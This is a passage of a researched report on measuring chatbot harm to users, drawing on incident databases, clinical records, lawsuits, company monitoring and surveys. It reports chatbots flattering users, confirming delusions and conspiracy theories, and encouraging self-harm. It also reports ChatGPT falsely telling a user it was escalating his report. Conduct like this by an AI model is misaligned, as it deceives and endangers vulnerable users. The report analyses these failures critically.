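*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* combines the three databases to study harm to people under 18. Of its 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The incidents involve all kinds of AI. In one, a school's weapons detector flagged a student's bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him.

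The researchers included an incident if AI was materially involved, at least one affected person was a minor, and the report had enough detail to classify. Two of them independently gave each incident one code for the harm to the child, one for the wider harm to society and one for the main failure behind it. On a random sample of 150 incidents, their agreement was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so the researchers call their findings about failures provisional.

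Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Many of these did not involve chatbots. Pupils at a Spanish school, for example, used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. Psychological harm accounts for another 409 incidents, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. The main failure was in how people deployed, governed or relied on the system in 779 incidents, and in the model's own behaviour in 196.

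These counts reflect what gets into the news, as the researchers acknowledge. They expect that emotional dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems are under-counted because they build up in private and rarely produce a reportable event. Their codebook had a category for desensitisation, but they assigned no incidents to it. This may be because AI has not desensitised any children, or because such cases are unlikely to become news stories.

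Giving each incident only one harm code also hides slow harm. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide in 2024 after a months-long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a companion service. The researchers coded the harm as loss of life, under physical harm, so the months of dependency appear only in the code for the failure. If the boy had become just as dependent but survived, his case would probably not be in the data.

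### What companies tell their investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, must describe their material risks in public filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these filings cover the harms in the three databases. From 9,001 incidents, they kept the 1,901 that involved a company with filings both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and the main model agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of each.

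For half of the incidents, the company did not mention the type of risk involved, either beforehand or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and concentrated power. They covered none of the 65 incidents of damage to the information ecosystem. The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or less than 2%.

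The test was lenient, because a general warning about the right type of risk counted as disclosure. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, counts as having disclosed this because its filings mentioned that type of risk, though not the student.

Disclosure has improved for many harms. The share of incidents with no matching warning in company filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it has stayed at 96% since 2024. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when someone can make them pay for it, and that damage spread across a society rarely gives any one person a claim. This is plausible, but they observed only what companies disclosed, not what each incident cost the company.

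The findings are weaker for chatbots than the large sample suggests. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, but the study excludes it because it was not registered with the SEC. Alphabet, Meta and Snap, which were registered, disclosed little about the risk of people relying too much on their chatbots or using them unsafely.

### Four million badly handled conversations

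Mengesha and colleagues' study of suicide and self-harm shows that the estimated number of harms can be far larger than the number of recorded cases. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, six of them about individual people. The researchers used a language model to estimate how many harms the 12 entries represented. It gave a range of 10,014 to 110,025, nearly all of it from two entries that each covered many users.

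They therefore made a separate estimate from usage figures, in three steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, kept the 18% who are American, and scaled up to include other chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. They multiplied by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gives about 51,000 conversations a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end.
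3. They multiplied by the share of such conversations that ChatGPT's default model handled badly, by encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. This is the share that fell from 60% to 8% during 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Badly handled conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share handled badly | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
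| Individual cases, AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 | |
| Individual cases, OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | |

To get the change in the share of bad conversations, divide their growth by the growth in all conversations. With these rounded numbers, that is 1.7/3, or about 0.57. The paper prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

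- Other chatbots and their users behave like ChatGPT and its users. This matters more for 2025, because ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years.
- The 0.15% figure, which OpenAI published in October 2025, applies to both years.
- Each user with such a conversation in a given week has exactly one.
- OpenAI's results on difficult conversations also apply to easier ones.
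- Everybody used the default model, and the models before GPT-4o, for which there are no figures, did as badly as GPT-4o.

The number of users and the 0.15% affect both the total and the badly handled part, so they mostly cancel out when we calculate the badly handled share. The drop in that share from 60% to 33% therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's grading of its own models. If OpenAI graded the newer models too generously, the true improvement was smaller.

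The yearly totals also don't show that the number of conversations chatbots handled badly rose and then fell. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 a week in January 2024, around 150,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. The weekly number ended slightly lower than it started, despite seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a year. Their overall result is that use grew while the harm per conversation fell. They give this a probability of 59%, and give 10% to both having grown. The rest covers cases too close to call. They based these probabilities on their own rough guesses about the uncertainty in each number.

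A user may ignore a bad reply and come to no harm, while another may die even though the chatbot's reply was faultless. The gap between four million badly handled conversations and six individual cases could mean that the database misses nearly all the harm, or that most bad replies do no lasting damage. These figures don't show which explanation is right. They also leave out any deaths that the other eight million conversations helped to prevent.

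### What doctors see

Clinicians can examine the patient, which journalists and database editors can't. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department after a week of sleeplessness, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. When she asked about past lives, the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

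Without the phone, the hospital would have had little reason to think of a chatbot. Even with it, the cause is uncertain. The girl also had cold symptoms and a slight fever, and doctors tested her extensively for a physical illness. Lack of sleep can contribute to psychosis, but it can also be a symptom.

In another case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behaviour and engagement with treatment, not the primary cause. They suggest that clinicians ask patients which chatbots they use, how often and what for. This would take little effort and make it easier to judge a chatbot's role, but *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that some patients mention using a chatbot without saying what they told it. The review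 also concludes that case reports can suggest a mechanism, such as flattering replies that reinforce a delusion, but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

Collecting more cases doesn't help if they all come from the same source. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a study of 36 cases from the media, in which adolescents had a disproportionate share of the severe outcomes. Adolescents may well be more vulnerable, but newspapers are also more likely to cover the suicide of a 15-year-old than that of a 50-year-old, and this difference in coverage alone would produce much the same pattern.

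The Danish study searched medical records instead of relying on media reports. This is active surveillance, a planned search for harm that does not depend on anyone reporting it. The researchers screened the electronic records of nearly 54,000 patients in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most commonly through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

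Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives seven in 10,000, which is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots harm patients. The search could find a case only if a member of staff had learned about the chatbot and written it down, so the true number could be far higher. It could also be lower, because some of the 38 patients might have got worse anyway. And the 54,000 include patients who never used a chatbot. For illustration, if a tenth of the 54,000 had used one, the 38 cases would be 70 in 10,000 users, and if half had, 14 in 10,000.

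The number of notes that mention harmful chatbot use rose over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, thinks part of the increase reflects greater awareness among staff, and that the recorded cases are only a small part of the total. He may be right, but the study can't show how many cases went unrecorded. The records also mention patients who used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Staff probably have less reason to write about a chatbot that causes no trouble, so the notes are a poor guide to the balance of benefit and harm.

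Aarhus University's search didn't depend on anyone filing a report, but somebody still had to notice the harm and connect it with the chatbot. The search also covered only the 54,000 people already in psychiatric care, so it would miss anyone who became ill for the first time and never saw a psychiatrist.

### What lawsuits reveal and settlements hide

Lawsuits can produce full transcripts, which databases and doctors usually lack. Relatives may find them on a phone or obtain them from the company. Transcripts are especially useful when harm develops slowly, because a reader has to follow the conversation over months to see the change. In the case of the 14-year-old on Character.AI, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out that the whole relationship could end in harm even if no single reply broke a safety rule.

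Lawsuits can also uncover a company's internal documents. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant records from the other, a process known as discovery. These records might show that a company had seen similar cases before, or that its managers had rejected a safeguard proposed by staff. Outside researchers can't compel a company to hand them over.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits over suicides and mental health harm among teenagers, CNN reported. A settlement can spare a family years of litigation, but it also means that no jury decides whether the chatbot caused the harm, and documents that would have come out at trial can stay private. The companies did not announce the terms, so the public doesn't know what the families may say or what happens to the evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*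 (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that manufacturers in other industries have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep product defects from the public.

Some cases reach a verdict. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. A verdict gives a public judgement about what caused the harm, at least for one plaintiff.

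The threat of legal discovery may also reduce the evidence available in future. McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that it makes companies reluctant to document harm, since an honest internal account of what went wrong would help a plaintiff's lawyer. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, recommends that company lawyers help turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make chatbots safer, but if the accounts stay inside the company, outsiders learn nothing about how much harm there was.

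Lawsuits are even more selective than the news. A lawsuit requires a serious injury, some evidence that ties it to the chatbot, and a lawyer who thinks the case is worth bringing. Milder harms, such as a year of slightly worse sleep, are unlikely to lead to one.

### What better reporting could fix

Most reform proposals combine several ways to report. Dixon and Frase's design for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) includes mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from organisations and professionals, and reports from the public. It adds a standard classification and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. CSET recommends all three kinds of reporting because each has failed elsewhere when used alone. In American healthcare, for instance, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared.

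*Mandatory reporting* mainly increases the share of known harms that companies report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers legally required to report submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the FDA's central reporting database. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and a vague or narrow duty is easy to avoid. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. A company could similarly avoid a duty to report harm "caused by" a chatbot by deciding that the user was already ill.

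*Protection for reporters* helps when people know about a problem but are afraid to report it. The usual model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over two million reports since 1975. It is run by NASA rather than the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details and passes the reports on to the regulator, which mostly can't use them to punish anyone. American railways copied the system, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be keener to join, because they compete fiercely and already share little.

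In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. But this protection would also prevent bereaved families from using the reports in court. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that learning from incidents and holding companies responsible may need separate systems.

*Public channels* would have helped the Utah mother, who suspected ChatGPT and could not find a number to call. Their location matters. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had problems with a product told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. This suggests putting a reporting button inside chatbots and sending a copy of each serious complaint to a regulator, so that the company is not the only one to see it.

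Several overlapping channels can work very well when people can tell that a harm has happened, as pilots usually can when a bird hits the plane. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator's systems, compared with about 6% of drug reactions in the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed. One central system gets most of the collision reports, and at least ten others add to it.

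Near-miss reports would include cases that many recipients now reject, such as the one in which a room-mate took the pills away. There could be many of these. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* recommends gathering data on small, frequent problems as well as rare, severe ones. However, near-miss reports would work poorly for harm that develops slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot, because there is no single moment when a person narrowly avoids it.

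Standard forms would make reports easier to combine. OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) proposes one, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* recommends that such forms record the child's age band and whether the child had used the system or was only affected by it. For chatbots, recording the model version and hours of use would be just as valuable. Forms improve the reports people submit and may keep some from being rejected, but they don't bring in reports of harms that nobody suspects.

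Independent investigators could help determine whether a chatbot contributed to harm in individual cases, especially if they could demand transcripts. They could have read the 14-year-old's conversations and published their findings whether or not his family settled, but they could not examine every suicide for a possible link to a chatbot.

McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems, because they have long experience of collecting such data and companies object less. He hopes they will include other harms later. This may be politically sensible, but it would delay the reporting of psychological harm from chatbots, where the records are weakest.

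Nearly all of these proposals depend on someone noticing that something is wrong. The exception is CSET's suggestion to explore collecting technical and contextual data about incidents automatically. For chatbots, much of that data would have to come from the conversations, which the companies already hold.

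## What companies can see in their own conversation data

Chatbot companies have written records of their products' replies to each user, so they can search for harm without waiting for a report. Company monitoring is a company's own analysis of conversations, automated flags and user ratings. It can find people who would never complain, and the company also knows how many people use the product, a figure public databases lack. But the company chooses what to look for and what to publish, and it sees only what users type.

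### From a message to a human reviewer

Most monitoring starts with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as "self-harm" and "harmless". Sidhu and colleagues describe fast classifiers that screen messages and replies during the conversation, and slower, more thorough ones that re-examine whatever the fast ones flag. Other programs periodically search stored logs for failures that the fast classifiers can't detect.

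Human reviewers then read some of the flagged conversations. A novelist's murder scene and a real threat can use the same words, and OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that automated systems may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing intent or nuance. OpenAI's reviewers can dismiss a flag, pass it on for closer review, ban the user or, in some cases, refer the matter to the police. Users can appeal.

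Monitoring mostly finds the problems a company chooses to look for. OpenAI's investigators used to search for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were happening, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

A correct flag also achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of the transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. If OpenAI was running those tools on the conversations at the time, they didn't stop the delusion. When Brooks realised what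 had happened and wanted OpenAI to know, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for internal review, so he could easily have believed that he had filed a report.

Problems that monitoring misses are hard to count because they are never flagged. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's generative-AI services between 2020 and 2024 and found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of faults, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite. The share for other cloud services was 13.7%, partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from older ones.

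Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 49.8% involved poor performance (such as slow responses), 35.7% failed deployments and 14.5% invalid model output. Invalid output is the closest of these to a harmful chatbot reply, and users were often the ones who noticed it. A monitor can easily send an alert when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour, but there is no similarly simple measure for detecting a reply that makes someone more paranoid.

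### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a company handles 100 million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 involves a user in a delusional crisis. That makes 10,000 such conversations a day. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would correctly flag 9,500 conversations and wrongly flag 999,900, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

The company could use a stricter classifier that wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations but catches only 70% of the crises. Or it could run a second classifier, as accurate as the original, on every conversation the original flags. The table compares these options, assuming that one reviewer can read 240 conversations a day.

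| | Original classifier | Stricter classifier | Original plus second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises flagged | 9,500 | 7,000 | 9,025 |
| Crises missed | 500 | 3,000 | 975 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 999,900 | 49,995 | 9,999 |
| Genuine flags | about 1 in 106 | about 1 in 8 | about 1 in 2 |
| Reviewers needed | about 4,200 | about 240 | about 80 |

The second check looks like the best option, but these numbers depend on the two classifiers making unrelated mistakes. Both would probably misclassify a short story about a man whose neighbours spy on him, so a real company would gain less from the second check.

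The number of reviewers matters. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. A company with too few reviewers might be tempted to set its classifiers to flag fewer messages, but it would then miss more crises. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that ChatGPT had already failed to block some content because a classifier rated it as less severe than it was.

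False alarms also make it hard to estimate how common a problem is. If the company in the example counted every flag of the original classifier as a crisis, it would report a rate of about 1%, a hundred times too high. It can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates:

*true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)*

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, this gives the right answer of 0.01%. But if the company believed the rate was 0.99%, an error of just a hundredth of a percentage point, it would get about 0.02%, double the right answer.

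### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

The 0.15% that Mengesha and colleagues used is one of three estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at about that time. In a given week:

- 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people;
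- 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people;
- 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or another 1.2 million.

Some users showed more than one sign, so adding these numbers would count those users more than once. The total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, and just under 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

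OpenAI calls these percentages initial estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. It also accepts some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and compares its detection to tests for rare diseases, as the example above does. The post doesn't give the error rates behind the three percentages, so outsiders can't correct the percentages for those errors.

A weekly figure also gives little indication of how many people are affected over a longer period. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and 62 million if they were different people each week. OpenAI could work out which is closer to the truth by following accounts over time.

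The percentages cover users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them, and some of these users may have found it helpful. The estimates show that large numbers of vulnerable people use the product, which is a good reason to test how it responds to them.

OpenAI asked clinicians to compare its models' replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and they found 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. Across the mental health topics, the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of their ratings. Because they disagreed about roughly a quarter of replies, no classifier can match all of them, and a company's score depends partly on whose judgement it adopts.

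In newer figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, about one in 300 conversations (0.33%) in December 2025 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and one in 1,200 showed severe attachment to the chatbot. Anthropic counted conversations instead of people, so someone who talks to Claude ten times during a crisis can be counted ten times. Its definition of vulnerability is also broader than suicidal planning. The 0.33% figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude's users are more troubled than ChatGPT's.

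### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Anthropic's figures come from a larger study of disempowerment, which is much harder to notice than a suicidal crisis. Disempowerment here means that a chatbot leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often this might happen.

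Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her partner is manipulative. If it says yes without hearing his side, she may come to believe something false about him. If it tells her that protecting herself matters more than talking things through, she may adopt that priority in place of her own. If it writes a break-up message that she sends unchanged, she may be doing something she wouldn't have done on her own.

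The researchers couldn't see what users truly valued or what happened to them afterwards, so they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower the user. This measure doesn't show how many people were harmed.

They used a tool called Clio, which analyses conversations without researchers reading them. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on each type of distortion. Finally, a model grouped similar conversations and wrote summaries that left out identifying details. The approximate rates were:

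| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a severe case of distorted beliefs, the chatbot might confirm that a government plot is real. Claude rarely invented such ideas. In the most common pattern, users proposed a theory, Claude agreed emphatically, with words like "CONFIRMED", and users built on its reply. Most of these conversations became more extreme.

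Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at a rate of one in 1,300, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of potential belief distortion daily. This assumes that its users and replies resemble Claude's, which they may not. About 40% of Claude conversations involved software development, where fewer than 1% had moderate or severe potential of any type, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A companion chatbot that people use mainly to talk about their relationships could therefore have a much higher overall rate, even if it behaved exactly like Claude.

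The severe rates are also sensitive to rating mistakes. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level of severity. But a moderate conversation rated as severe passes this test. Moderate belief distortion is about five times as common as severe, so if the model rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those conversations would make up more than half of the severe cases. The rates are therefore best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

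Some users gave signs that the harm had actually happened. About one conversation in 2,100 showed that a user had adopted a false belief, and one in 5,600 that a user had taken an action at odds with their values. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once. Others ended relationships over conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. These rates are probably underestimates, because the study could detect such effects only if the user mentioned them in the same conversation.

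Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise may not mean that Claude became worse. It roughly coincided with the release of two new models, but it was gradual, and a change in the model alone should have caused a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The mix of conversations that users rate could also have changed. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about bad code. If the code improves and 400 of those complaints disappear, the disempowering share rises from 2% to 3.3% with no additional harm. Personal topics did become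 more common in the sample, but the rate also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't be the whole explanation. Sharma and colleagues could not separate the remaining causes.

### Ratings before and after users acted

User ratings can be a misleading way to find bad conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation, for all three types of distortion.

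Ratings fell well below average when users appeared to have acted on the advice and, in doing so, gone against their own values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. Users expressed regret in many of these conversations. But users who appeared to have acted on a false belief still gave above-average ratings. They thought the chatbot had helped them discover the truth, so they had no reason to complain.

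This is evidence for the kind of harm that goes unreported because the user welcomes it. But only some users rate conversations, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of something else in it. No one knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Companies also use ratings to improve their models. Training a chatbot to earn more thumbs up can make it more flattering, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. To see whether more careful training avoids this, Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Such models score possible replies while a chatbot is being trained. For each of 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to overstep, they had the preference model score up to 32 replies and selected the one with the highest score. The preference model was less biased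 than raw ratings, since this didn't substantially increase the share of disempowering replies, but it didn't reduce that share either.

### What a conversation leaves out

A company usually can't see what happens to users after they close the app. If a man resigns from his job on a chatbot's advice and regrets it six months later, he is unlikely to return to the conversation to say so. Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation separately, so someone who asks about the same fear in 50 short conversations could look like 50 people with a mild worry. Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in its safeguards, which work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

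People also use more than one product. A teenager might do homework with ChatGPT and spend the night talking to a companion chatbot, and OpenAI would see only the homework. If she then slept badly and failed an exam, neither company's data would show the whole sequence of events.

Other people appear in the data only as the user describes them, so a partner whom the chatbot calls "toxic" can't dispute it. In the Claude study, potentially distorted beliefs were most often about what somebody else thinks or feels.

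Even a complete transcript may not show whether someone is in danger. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that two people can write much the same thing when one is agitated and certain and the other is calm and open to doubt. Psychiatrists know that some of their highest-risk patients say the least, while others whose thoughts seem completely detached from reality pose no risk to anyone. A better classifier would not solve this, because the missing information isn't in the text.

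### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. She killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). About 25 other people were injured (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

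OpenAI's systems had flagged her account eight months earlier, in June 2025, for the "furtherance of violent activities", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the messages and some saw them as warning signs. OpenAI banned the account but decided not to tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan.

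Monitoring worked here in that the classifier flagged the right person and people read what she had written. OpenAI then had to judge how much evidence justifies calling the police. Its decision looks terrible in hindsight, but judging it fairly requires knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned whose owners never hurt anyone.

The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy disclosed that the company had found a second account only after the shooter's name became public (O'Leary, 2026). O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already relaxed its criteria "several months ago", so a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to refer the case. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have reported the June account. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better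 detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

It is less clear whether OpenAI reviewed old cases. Canada's AI minister said the company would review earlier flags under its new standards, but *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The family of a seriously injured girl has sued the company for negligence.

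*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24, describes a Florida case that ended differently. A 25-year-old man repeatedly told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI informed the FBI, and local police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. His lawyer said he had never owned the guns he described, which shows how hard it is to judge danger from text, even when a report seems plainly justified.

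OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this is an increase. The total also doesn't show how many referrals were justified. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). To be useful, the report would need to include the number of flags, how many of them people reviewed, and what happened after the referrals.

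The public learned about the June flag only because of the shooting. Slow harm rarely ends in an event that would force a company to disclose what it knew. Police referrals wouldn't fill this gap, because they concern users who may attack someone, not users the chatbot has harmed. Allan Brooks threatened nobody, so a stricter referral rule would not have helped him.

### The cost to privacy

Closer monitoring means more strangers read private conversations, and most of the people affected have done nothing wrong. In the example with 100 million conversations, reviewing every flag from the original classifier would expose almost a million harmless conversations a day. Employees and contractors may also read conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive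 and personal, to improve OpenAI's models.

Governments can ask for stored conversations too. OpenAI says it received 75 government requests for the content of users' data in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to 62 of them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* shows that the number of requests rose to 146 in the first half of 2026. If users expect that a confession could reach the police, some will stop confiding in chatbots. The company would then miss the warning signs, and a person in a crisis might lose the only place they were willing to talk about it.

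How much monitoring intrudes on privacy depends on its purpose. Stopping an attack requires identifying the user and reading what they wrote, but a company can estimate how often its chatbot encourages delusions without knowing who the users are. A tool like Clio can produce the figures without researchers reading anyone's conversations. Its summaries sometimes misrepresent the conversations, but this seems acceptable for measuring diffuse harm. The law professor Michael Geist makes a similar distinction in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), which responds to Tumbler Ridge by calling for more openness from companies instead of more reports to the police.

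Anonymous summaries still can't connect a conversation with what happened to the user afterwards. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes making that connection with patients' consent. Clinicians would file brief reports when they suspect that a chatbot contributed to an episode of illness, and invite the patient to donate the chat transcripts. Researchers would link the transcripts to health records, including hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. To protect donors, they would collect as little data as possible, store names separately and use secure systems with strict access controls.

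Collecting transcripts from patients through their clinicians would provide the outcomes that company data lack, and patients would decide whether to share their conversations. But the clinician would first have to suspect that a chatbot was involved, and some of the worst-affected patients would be too ill to consent or already dead. Patients' transcripts alone also couldn't show which conversations are dangerous, because flattering replies might appear just as often in the conversations of people who stayed well. Researchers would need to recruit similar users who had not become ill and ask for their transcripts too.

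## What surveys and experiments on users show

Company data usually end when the user closes the app. Researchers have to question or test people to find out whether they are lonelier, more dependent or worse at maths after using a chatbot for weeks. Surveys can reach people who would never file a report, including those who are happy with their chatbot. Experiments change how people use chatbots, which helps show which effects the chatbots cause.

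### What surveys add to reports

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Respondents did not need to suspect a chatbot of causing harm or know where to complain to be counted.

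Surveys can also show how common a behaviour is among all users, which volunteered cases can't. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 accounts of people who spiralled into delusion while using chatbots. Its founder estimates in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) that only about 5% of these conversations began with someone looking for therapy. To judge whether looking for therapy is risky, we need to compare that figure with the share of all users who do it. One survey that Mills Rodrigo cites found that 13.1% of people aged 13 to 21 had asked AI for mental health advice. The lower share among the project's cases doesn't establish that these users are at lower risk, because the cases aren't limited to young people, and someone who confided in a chatbot as a therapist may be less willing to send a stranger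 the transcript.

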